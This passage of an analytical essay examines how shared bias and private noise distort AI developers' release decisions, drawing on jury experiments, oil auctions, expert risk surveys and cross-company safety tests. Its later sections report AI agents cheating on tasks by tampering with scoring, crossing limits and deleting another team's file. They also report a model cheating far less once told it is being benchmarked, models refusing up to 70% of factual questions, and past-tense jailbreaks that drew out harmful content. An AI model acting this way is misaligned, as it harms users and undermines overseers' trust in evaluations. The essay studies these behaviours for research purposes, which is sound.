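For example, a developer might have an estimate of +0.8 and expect the industry to overrate systems by 0.5, with τ² equal to 1 and shared and private variances of 0.5 each. Subtracting the expected bias leaves 0.3, and dividing by 2 gives 0.15. This is barely above zero, so a lone developer would go ahead. One of five should not, because it also has to allow for the decisive case. Its threshold is the expected bias plus the threshold from the table, 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, which is well above its estimate.

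With a prior mean of 0, shrinking changes the size of the guess but not its sign, so only the subtraction affects the decision. Shrinking matters more if most disputed systems are harmful. If their average value is −1, the same estimate of +0.8 gives −1 + (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = −0.35, and even a lone developer should hold back.

Developers who correct for how many of them there are still need to correct for bias. If five developers use a line of 0.81 but overlook a shared optimism of 0.5, their chance of releasing a system worth −1 rises from 12% to about 28%.

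Finding μ_b is difficult. A developer can't learn it from its peers, since it can't detect a shared bias from either the gaps between their estimates or the average. In the numerical case above, the standard deviation of a developer's uncertainty about V is 0.71 after one estimate. An unlimited number of peers' estimates would reduce this only to 0.58.

Comparing developers with outsiders can show that somebody is biased, but not who. If developers average +0.8 and outside experts average −0.7, the developers may be 1.5 too hopeful, or the outsiders 1.5 too fearful. A developer that is sure it is neutral will conclude that the outsiders are biased. *Learning Source Biases* (2023) studies this kind of mistake with a similar model, in which each source's signal is the truth plus a bias and an error. In its example, a manager misjudges the biases of familiar evaluators, perhaps because he is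 unconsciously biased himself, and may persistently underrate minority employees as a result.

### Do people reason this way?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can apply the full calculation. It requires an estimate of how many others could act, and the best threshold for acting also depends on the prior, the size of the errors and the others' strategies. People also seldom have a single number for the value of a real decision. They suggest a simpler rule, which is to imagine a vote among everyone able to act and go ahead only if a majority would approve. Even if people predict such votes badly, the rule helps as long as the most optimistic realize that they are unusually optimistic.

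Jury experiments test the reasoning directly. When a conviction must be unanimous, one vote for acquittal frees the defendant, just as one developer's decision is enough for a release. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence is therefore like a developer with a favourable signal, and sometimes should vote guilty anyway.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave students this problem using coloured balls. Each student privately drew a ball that pointed to the correct verdict 70% of the time, and earned 50 cents if the group got the verdict right and 5 cents if it didn't. According to the theory, students with an "innocent" ball should have voted guilty 31% of the time in unanimous juries of three and 65% of the time in unanimous juries of six. They did so 36% and 48% of the time. When a majority was enough to convict, they did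 so only 14% of the time. Many of the students therefore allowed for the decisive case, and they adjusted more in juries of six than in juries of three, but still not enough.

Later results are broadly similar. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, places its results among a growing number showing that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Participants in most of these experiments know exactly how accurate their signals are, but AI developers do not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld that information and found that people could still vote strategically.

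Companies with a lot of money at stake can do better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, compared bids in US auctions of offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970 with what each tract turned out to be worth. Oil companies often shared the cost of a seismic survey but interpreted the data very differently. At any given bid, the tracts that a company won were worth less on average than all the tracts that received that bid. The average difference, in 1982 dollars, was $2.73 million where six or fewer large bidders were interested and $6.13 million where more were.

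Most of the companies allowed for the winner's curse. The data were inconsistent with a model in which bidders ignored what they could infer from winning. Bidders got the size of the correction about right on the more competitive tracts, but still overestimated values on the less competitive ones. Texaco was an exception among the twelve largest bidders, because it didn't allow for the curse and even bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on.

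One developer that doesn't add this caution can undo much of the others', whereas Texaco's mistake in an auction mainly cost Texaco. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance of releasing a system worth −1 is 8% if each goes ahead only on an estimate above 1.13. It rises to 21% if one of them goes ahead on any positive estimate.

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) explains such failures by a general tendency to underestimate how much other people's actions reveal about what they know. For example, suppose a used car is offered for $1,000 and is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which, and will sell at that price only if the car is worthless. A buyer who overlooks this thinks the car is worth $1,500 on average and buys it.

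Eyster and Rabin measure the tendency with a number χ, which is 0 for people who take full account of what others' actions reveal and 1 for people who ignore it. In laboratory auctions with four to seven bidders, their estimates of χ mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.9. The jury data fit less well, because students in juries of six erred in the direction Eyster and Rabin expected but those in juries of three erred slightly in the other direction. Eyster and Rabin also cite an earlier study of oil auctions, in which 13 of 18 firms would have made more money by reducing all their bids by a constant factor.

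If five developers with independent errors had a χ of 0.5, they would set their line at about 0.66 instead of 1.13, and would release a system worth −1 about 22% of the time. Partial awareness of the curse would prevent most harmful releases, but the chance of one would still be nearly three times as high as with a line of 1.13.

Experience seems to help. In one laboratory auction, the best-fitting χ was 1.48 for inexperienced bidders, which is beyond complete neglect, and 0.63 for experienced ones. Oil companies could also learn from drilling the tracts they won. But an AI developer that holds back usually doesn't find out whether it was right, so it has fewer chances to learn how much caution to add.

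## How to estimate shared bias and private noise from data

The formulas in the earlier sections require values for the shared bias b, the private noise σ_e and the error correlation ρ. An analyst can estimate at most σ_e from a single disputed release, because a shared bias doesn't affect the spread of the estimates.

*Bias, Information, Noise* calls separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible." When the forecasts are probabilities, the problem remains even after the outcome is known. The statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. She lost, but a candidate with a true 70% chance loses three times in ten, and nobody can rerun the election to check whether 70% was right.

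With so few developers, even the private noise is hard to measure. If errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the noise's standard deviation, calculated from five estimates, runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the measured value. The five estimates in the running example have a standard deviation of about 0.90, which gives an interval of 0.54 to 2.59. If the group has no shared bias and the system is worth −1, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is about 15% with a standard deviation of 0.54 and 88% with one of 2.59. Ten developers would narrow the interval to between 0.69 and 1.83 times the measured value, but there may not be ten at the frontier.

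Economists have a similar problem when they use disagreement among forecasters to measure uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, showed that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability forecasters expect from shocks common to all of them. How well disagreement measures uncertainty therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead they forecast. An analyst could use this result before the truth is known by asking each developer how uncertain it is. If developers report an error variance of 1.4 and their estimates have a variance of 0.6, the shared part should be about 0.8. But this only works if developers know how uncertain they should be, and it can't reveal a fixed bias they are unaware of.

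### Using many resolved forecasts

An analyst can separate the parts of the error with resolved forecasts, which are predictions whose true answers are now known. Suppose N developers have each answered the same K questions. Subtracting the true answer from each estimate gives the error of developer i on question k:

error = b_k + e_ik

Here b_k is the shared bias on question k, and e_ik is private noise. The shared bias varies from question to question around a lasting average μ_b, with variance σ_b². The calculation has four steps.

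1. Average all the errors. The result estimates μ_b, the constant part of the shared bias.
2. For each question, compute the variance of the developers' errors around that question's average, dividing by N − 1. The mean of these variances, W, estimates σ_e². The shared bias has no effect on W.
3. Compute the variance of the K question averages, dividing by K − 1, and call it B. Each average still contains some private noise, so B estimates σ_b² + σ_e²/N.
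4. Subtract that noise to get the variance of the question-specific shared error, σ_b² ≈ B − W/N. The error correlation ρ is then about (B − W/N) / (B − W/N + W).

The errors below are invented. They show how five developers, A to E, might have done on four resolved questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.2 | 0.565 |
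| 2 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.550 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 | 0.635 |

The average error is +0.5, so these developers appear to overrate things by half a unit. The mean of the last column is W = 0.59. The four question averages have a variance of B = 0.55, and subtracting 0.59/5 leaves 0.43 as the variance of the question-specific shared error. The estimate of ρ is therefore 0.43/(0.43 + 0.59) = 0.42. In small samples B − W/N can be negative, and analysts then usually treat the shared variance as zero.

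Four questions are far too few to estimate the constant bias reliably. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.7, so the data don't establish whether these developers are too hopeful or too fearful. Adding developers would hardly help, because each question provides only one draw of the shared error. The standard error of the bias estimate is 0.37 with five developers and would still be 0.33 with an unlimited number. With five developers and 55 questions, it would fall to 0.10.

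Private noise is easier to measure than shared error because every question allows a new comparison among all the developers. With 40 questions and five developers, the 95% interval for σ_e runs from 0.90 to 1.12 times the measured value. The analyst computes the shared error from the standard deviation of the question averages, which has a wider interval of 0.82 to 1.28 times its measured value.

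An analyst who treats each answer as independent evidence will be overconfident. For the ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, treating the votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85.

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, derived closely related formulas for stock analysts who predict companies' earnings. They use the average squared error of the mean forecast instead of B, because they assume that analysts have no constant bias. If that assumption is wrong, their estimate of the question-specific shared error also includes the constant bias. With the invented data above, their formula gives a ρ of 0.48 instead of 0.42.

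Barron and colleagues say the only strong assumption in their model is that information shared by any two analysts is shared by all. This assumption would fail for a group of American and Chinese developers if each country's developers had their own shared error. The correlation should then be computed separately for pairs from the same country and pairs from different countries.

The same data can show whether one developer is consistently more hopeful than the others. In the table, the developers' averages range only from +0.40 to +0.63, so none stands out. If one developer consistently averaged +1.5, it would probably be the one that repeatedly went ahead.

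Researchers can estimate how much of a person's error is lasting by asking them the same question twice. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) estimates that passing noise makes up at least 20% of a person's own error if the second guess comes immediately and at least 49% if it comes three weeks later. A person can average out the passing part by combining their own repeated guesses, but averaging out the lasting part requires guesses from different people.

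### Bias, information and noise in probability forecasts

Many forecasts are probabilities that an event will happen, and the procedure above doesn't suit these very well. A forecaster who says 2% when the true chance is 1% is off by only one percentage point, but has estimated twice the true risk. Probabilities also can't go below 0 or above 100%, which limits how much noise a group with a large bias can show. The model in *Bias, Information, Noise* avoids this by moving both the forecast and the outcome to an unbounded scale.

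In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is greater than zero. Z* represents the sum of all the evidence bearing on the event, including evidence nobody has yet. It is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is set to match how often such events happen. Each forecaster forms an imperfect reading of it, Z, which is also hidden. Three parameters then describe a group of forecasters:

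- bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z*, meaning how far the two move together, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for complete knowledge;
- noise, δ, is the remaining variance of Z, which has nothing to do with the outcome.

A coin example shows how information, noise and bias differ. Someone estimating the chance that two fair tosses will both be heads should say 25%. If they learn the result of the first toss, they should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. Their forecasts now vary, but the variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. If they instead learn the result of an unrelated toss and mistake it for the first one, their forecasts vary just as much, but all of the variation is noise. If they wrongly think the coin lands heads 60% of the time, their initial forecast is biased, at 36% instead of 25%.

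The three parameters can't be estimated without a further assumption. A perfectly rational forecaster who knew their own bias and noise would correct for both, so their forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. The model therefore assumes that forecasters don't know about their bias and noise, and report the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)) as if both were zero. This assumption is more plausible when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy, since they will try to remove any errors they know about.

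The researchers applied the model to a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people forecast political and economic events. They restated each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change. The table compares untrained individuals with superforecasters, the top 2% of performers, who worked in teams. The forecasts were made 30 days before each question was settled.

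| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounted for the largest part of the superforecasters' advantage, equal to 23.5% of the untrained group's modelled score. Lower bias accounted for 15.0% and better information for 8.1%. A short course in probability, designed to reduce bias, improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Of the three methods tested, only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The researchers estimated that removing all noise would improve the score by about 50%, and removing all bias by about 25%.

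In the model behind these figures, noise is any variation unrelated to the outcome, including variation that forecasters share. If a misleading news report makes everyone too hopeful about one question, the model counts this as noise, but here it is a shared bias on that question. The figures therefore don't mean that private noise matters twice as much as shared bias among AI developers. The model also estimates how much forecasters' readings vary together, but that covariance includes real information they share as well as shared error.

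The choice of scale also affects whether a group appears biased. In this comparison, the events happened about 20% of the time, and the estimated parameters imply an average forecast of about 37% from untrained individuals. Even without bias, their noise would have raised the average to about 28%, because random errors on the model's scale raise low probabilities more than they reduce them. For a 2% chance of disaster, unbiased forecasters with a noise of 1 would give an average probability of about 7%. An analyst who averaged these probabilities would wrongly conclude that the group had a shared bias towards fear.

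The method needs a lot of data. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, with typically 50 to 120 people answering each one. The three components explain the improvement that the model predicts, which can differ from the actual improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which used the same method on language models, found differences between the two of roughly one to two percentage points of the original score.

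### Measuring shared errors among AI judges

Shared errors are much easier to measure among AI models than among companies, because researchers can ask models as many questions as they like. For the panel of nine models described earlier, Kohli sampled equal numbers of questions with low, medium and high disagreement among human annotators.

Kohli scored each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then computed the correlation between the scores of each pair of models. The 36 correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. With that average, the formula for the effective number of judges gives 2.18.

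To see how much this depended on the choice of questions, Kohli drew 10,000 samples from the 1,000 questions, allowing repeats. In 95% of the samples, the effective number fell between 2.07 and 2.31. This interval doesn't account for the choice of models, so a different panel could give a different result.

Even independent judges tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. To test whether this explained the correlation between models' errors, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty explained little of it. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

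Changing the instructions hardly changed the result, although asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Errors were only slightly more similar between models from the same company than between models from different companies, and the pair with the most similar errors was a model from Anthropic and one from Google. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* similarly found that neither the model family nor the style of the instructions explained the errors its judges shared.

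The errors themselves may show which way a group is biased, which correlations don't. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, 51% of the mistakes were labeling two sentences as contradictory when they weren't, though contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier crowd of 12 language models that did about as well as 925 people on 31 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But the models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, which *Decision System Engineering* interprets as a shared tendency to say yes that averaging didn't remove.

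Two features of Kohli's study limit what we can infer from it about ρ. First, 0.391 is the correlation between models' answers when scored as right or wrong. As with developers' yes-or-no decisions, this understates the correlation between the underlying errors, which would be about 0.6 if those errors were normally distributed. Second, the answer key was the majority opinion of human annotators. Ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models, but a majority opinion can't reveal an error that most people make. The same problem would arise if someone graded AI developers against the consensus of experts who use the developers' own safety tests.

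### Where measurements of developers go wrong

Developers' risk estimates can also differ because they define the risk differently. One developer may give the chance of human extinction this century, another the chance that AI kills a million people within ten years, and a third the chance that its next model escapes control. They could agree on every fact and still answer 1%, 5% and 20%. The procedure would treat these differences as private noise and so underestimate ρ. To avoid this error, an analyst has to give every developer the same written question, with a date by which the event must happen and a rule for deciding whether it did.

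**Strategic statements.** A company may tell investors that its product is safe, or tell legislators that the danger justifies rules its rivals would struggle to meet. If all developers publicly understate the risk by the same amount, their statements will show a shared bias that may not affect their decisions. If they understate it by different amounts, the statements will contain extra private noise. Barron and colleagues mention the same problem with stock analysts, who had incentives to publish optimistic forecasts. But later research found that this optimism had disappeared from quarterly forecasts for the largest American companies by 1993.

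Private answers rewarded for accuracy are more trustworthy, but competition can distort those too. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters in the tournament became more biased than ordinary teams. The researchers suspect that some of them, hoping to finish first, reported a chance of zero when surprises were still possible. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% almost always improves the score slightly, but occasionally it brings a large penalty.

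*The Oracle's Fingerprint* notes that seeing other people's predictions can make opinions less diverse and the group less accurate. Suppose five developers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, but each publishes a number halfway between its own estimate and the group's average. The private variance in the published numbers falls from 1 to 0.25, and the apparent correlation between the developers' errors, ρ, rises from 0 to about 0.38. These figures are correct if the developers have changed their minds. If each still acts on its original estimate, the chance that at least one releases a system worth −1 remains 57.8%, but an analyst using the published numbers would put it at about 20%.

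Questions with factual answers keep differences in values out of the data, since developers' values don't affect whether a model passes a test. But the answers don't show how well developers judge the size of a gain or loss, which is also part of their estimate of net value. The analyst would have to ask separately how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be.

Estimates of shared bias and private noise can rest on too few independent questions. Ten questions about when AI will pass ten different exams may all depend on how quickly models improve overall. If developers misjudge that trend, they will make the same error ten times, and the analyst will learn little more than from one question. The tournament avoided most of this problem by asking about subjects as different as Arctic sea ice and the Syrian civil war. Even so, *Bias, Information, Noise* warns that economic events,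 for example, may depend heavily on one underlying process. When AI models do the forecasting, the analyst also has to check that their training data didn't include the answers.

### From capability forecasts to catastrophic risk

Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do can often be checked within a few years, so they are the easiest source of data on developers' errors. But a developer deciding whether to release a system also has to judge the chance of disaster, and one who forecasts capabilities well may not judge that chance well.

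An error about capability affects both the expected gain and the expected harm. In the earlier example, a release with a gain of 1 and a 2% chance of a loss of 100 is worth −1. A developer that underestimates the system's capabilities might underestimate both the gain and the chance of disaster by a fifth. It would then value the release at 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, which is 0.2 too high. If the true chance of disaster were 0.5%, the release would be worth +0.5, and the same mistake would give 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, which is 0.1 too low. A shared error about capabilities can therefore make developers either too hopeful or too fearful about a release.

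Even perfect capability forecasts leave much of the risk unknown. A developer may correctly predict that a model can help design a pathogen, but it also has to judge whether the safeguards will hold, whether anyone will try to misuse the model and whether they could carry out the rest of the plan. Two developers with the same capability forecasts could still differ tenfold in their estimates of the final risk.

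The mix of shared and private error may also change with the time horizon. Barron and colleagues cite a study by Byard of stock analysts' information before companies announced their annual earnings. Private information supplied 20% of total precision (the inverse of error variance) a year before the announcement and 56% just before it. If the analysts were equally well informed, these figures imply that their error correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.44. If AI forecasts behave the same way, a ρ measured on questions that resolve within months would be too low for dangers many years away.

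An analyst could try to correct for the gap by assuming that only part of the capability bias carries over to catastrophe forecasts. If the shared errors on the two kinds of question have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3, a shared error of +0.5 on capabilities predicts a shared error of only +0.15 on catastrophe, and 91% of the variance in the catastrophe error remains unexplained. The 0.3 would also be a guess, because measuring the correlation requires resolved forecasts of catastrophe.

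Records of disaster forecasts and their outcomes would be hard to use even if they existed. Suppose developers estimate that a certain kind of release has a 1% chance of causing disaster, and the true chance is 2%. An analyst would need about 800 independent releases of that kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Forecasts of less extreme events that could lead to disaster would provide data sooner. For example, developers could predict whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month of release, or whether a later test will find a dangerous capability that the first tests missed. Errors on these questions should be more relevant to catastrophic risk than errors about exam scores, although a developer could predict every broken safeguard correctly and still misjudge how often one leads to disaster.

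## Evidence on private noise: how far developers and experts disagree about risk

The available evidence on private noise consists of public statements, surveys of experts, and tests that different people have run on the same AI systems, rather than resolved forecasts from every developer. Disagreement in this evidence also has other causes, including differently worded questions and real differences between systems, so the amount of disagreement is closer to an upper limit on private noise than to a measurement of it.

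### What the heads of AI companies have said

According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his "p(doom)" in September 2025, he said he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, though Amodei's words could also cover lesser disasters. Two years earlier, he had told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

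Elon Musk of SpaceXAI has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives an estimate of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher who does not run a developer.

These figures are easier to compare as log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A difference of 0.7 in log-odds means that one person's odds are about twice another's, so the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 20% to 34%.

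| Who and when | Stated chance | Of what | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI going wrong | −2.20 to −1.39 |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | −1.10 |
| Musk, reported September 2026 | Up to 20% | Apparently human extinction | −1.39 at most |
| Hinton, reported September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | −2.20 to −1.39 |

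Musk's upper figure and Amodei's answer are only 0.29 apart, which gives a standard deviation of 0.20. But with only two answers, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.09 to 6.5, so we can tell almost nothing about how widely the group disagrees. Amodei's own answer also rose by at least 0.29 in two years. He may have learned something, or he may have had different outcomes in mind each time.

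Executives who publish a risk estimate may also differ from those who don't. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to publish a figure, so the missing estimates could be much lower. Those who do speak may have other motives. Axios reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote about the danger of superintelligence in 2026, many people took his post for a blunder or "fear marketing" before the company's stock market listing.

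The head of a company does not necessarily speak for everyone who shapes its decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology.

An even larger problem is that p(doom) is an estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, not of V, the value of a release. Two executives could both put that chance at 25% and still disagree about whether their next models would raise it. If one thought a release would add a percentage point of risk, and the other thought it would lower the risk by keeping a more careful company in the lead, their estimates of V would have opposite signs.

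### How widely experts disagree

For each risk they knew about, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

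The study gives an average for each risk with a 95% interval. The width of that interval depends on how much the experts disagreed and how many of them answered, so we can work backwards to the standard deviation of their answers:

standard deviation ≈ √n × width of the interval / 3.92

For dangerous capabilities, this is √120 × 9.5 / 3.92, or about 27 percentage points. The five risks that the experts considered most severe give these results:

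| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 | 29 points |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 | 20 points |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 | 20 points |

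The fourth column counts everyone who claimed expertise in a risk. If a fifth of them skipped the question, the standard deviations would be about a tenth smaller.

Every standard deviation in the table is larger than the average beside it. Since no answer can be below zero, there must be many low answers and a few very high ones. If the experts' log-odds for dangerous capabilities follow a normal curve, the median answer is about 9%, less than half the average. A quarter of the experts would then be below about 2% and another quarter above about 33%. The standard deviation of their log-odds would be about 2.3, so an expert one standard deviation above the median would give odds ten times as high as the median expert's. A distribution with more answers very close to zero would imply a larger standard deviation in log-odds.

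Experts could see one another's answers and reasons between rounds and revise their own, and 214 completed all three rounds. The averages and intervals don't show how far individuals moved. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, so keeping them took no effort. Still, the table shows how much experts disagreed after they had a chance to learn from one another. The researchers report that experts' severity estimates differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophe, and that experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI.

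Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguity in the question. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, so one expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of financial losses. One participant asked whether to count all the harm that AI causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Experts may also have imagined different policies. When the researchers asked them to assume "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a drop of 0.7 in log-odds. Two experts who agreed about everything except what governments will do could differ by that much.

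The panel also differs from a group of developers. Only nine members worked at a frontier AI company. All the panelists were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. They note that participants in earlier forecasting tournaments estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, although those tournaments counted only events that caused about 800 million deaths or more.

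AI researchers as a whole are also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The wording alone therefore changed the share by 13 percentage points.

### Why exchanging arguments changed so little

If experts disagreed because they had seen different evidence, sharing it should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

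Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

Differences in values can't directly explain this gap, because the participants were estimating the probability of a catastrophe, not how bad it would be. Missing data is also an unlikely explanation, since they had weeks to exchange evidence. Different priors are a better explanation. Someone who expects the world to change slowly needs far stronger evidence of an approaching catastrophe than someone who considers rapid change normal. Some participants may have been reluctant to back down, but that wouldn't explain why they expected so little from future evidence.

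The same two groups disagreed much less about a broader question. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. The gap between the groups was 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 on the narrower question. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe over the thousand years. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI might do severe damage and what form the damage would take. The size of private noise therefore depends on which question about AI risk is asked.

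The gap of 5.3 also exaggerates ordinary disagreement, because the institute chose people who disagreed. Still, the experiment shows how private noise could survive even if developers shared their safety data. A prior that is too hopeful is an error in a developer's model, and it affects every decision the developer makes. As in the earlier example of repeated releases, at least one harmful release is less likely when errors last than when they are new each time. But the same developers would repeatedly make the harmful releases, and more data before each decision might not stop them.

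### When two developers tested the same models

OpenAI and Anthropic provided a more direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But they refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they couldn't search the web. They were also more easily fooled than OpenAI's o3 by harmful requests put in the past tense. For example, both described tactics for promoting racism when asked which had worked "in the past".

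Anthropic found different weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

OpenAI seems to have learned little new about its models' weaknesses from Anthropic's tests. It wrote that the weaknesses they exposed "generally align with our own active research priorities." The scenarios were newer, and some covered areas such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" that OpenAI's usual tests did not. The overlap suggests that the two companies shared much of their understanding of what was wrong with OpenAI's models, though a company has an obvious reason to say that it already knew about its faults.

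The exercise also revealed that errors in automatic grading are a source of private noise. In one test, OpenAI tried to trick models into answering forbidden questions and scored the answers with an automatic grader. The Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models. After reading a large selection of the answers, the researchers concluded that most of this difference came from grading mistakes. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often failed answers that politely steered the user towards something harmless. For example, when a user asked how to disguise discrimination against prospective tenants, Opus 4 gave advice on choosing tenants by objective and legal criteria, and the grader counted this as a failure.

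The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. A developer that relied on the grader's automatic scores would have overestimated the danger of a rival's models while judging its own more accurately. This kind of error depends on which developer is testing whose model, so it would make developers' estimates differ more.

These results do not quantify private noise. The companies used different tests, so they did not measure the same quantity. OpenAI, which had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, warned against exact comparisons. Both companies also studied models that were already public, and neither estimated the chance that releasing them would lead to disaster.

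### Do developers disagree, or do their systems differ?

Developers could reach different conclusions about their own systems because some systems really are safer. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and counts actions such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

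The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. In log-odds, these four rates have a standard deviation of about 2.0, close to the 2.3 estimated for the experts' views on dangerous capabilities. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate in the test.

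If OpenAI released a model that SpaceXAI would have held back, or the reverse, the reason could therefore be a difference between their models rather than an error by either company. But it is hard to say how much of a difference in the chance of a disaster the difference in cheating implies. An agent that deletes a colleague's file was careless about limits, which might matter a great deal in a more powerful system, but its action doesn't show that it could or would cause a catastrophe.

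Differences between systems can't explain all the disagreement described so far. The experts in the Delphi study all rated the same risks, and the two groups of forecasters answered the same questions. Amodei and Musk were talking about AI in general. If their own companies' models had shaped their answers, Musk should have given the higher figure, but Amodei did. This is weak evidence, though, because it involves only two people.

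Cheating rates also depend on who does the testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports another set of tests, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan had measured 4.1% for both. Harder scenarios could explain the higher rates, but not why only one tester found a difference between the models.

In one of peralice's scenarios, adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, a change of 1.9 in log-odds. That is almost as large as the standard deviation between the four companies' models. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, two developers could run nearly identical tests on the same model and reach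 very different conclusions about how dangerous it is.

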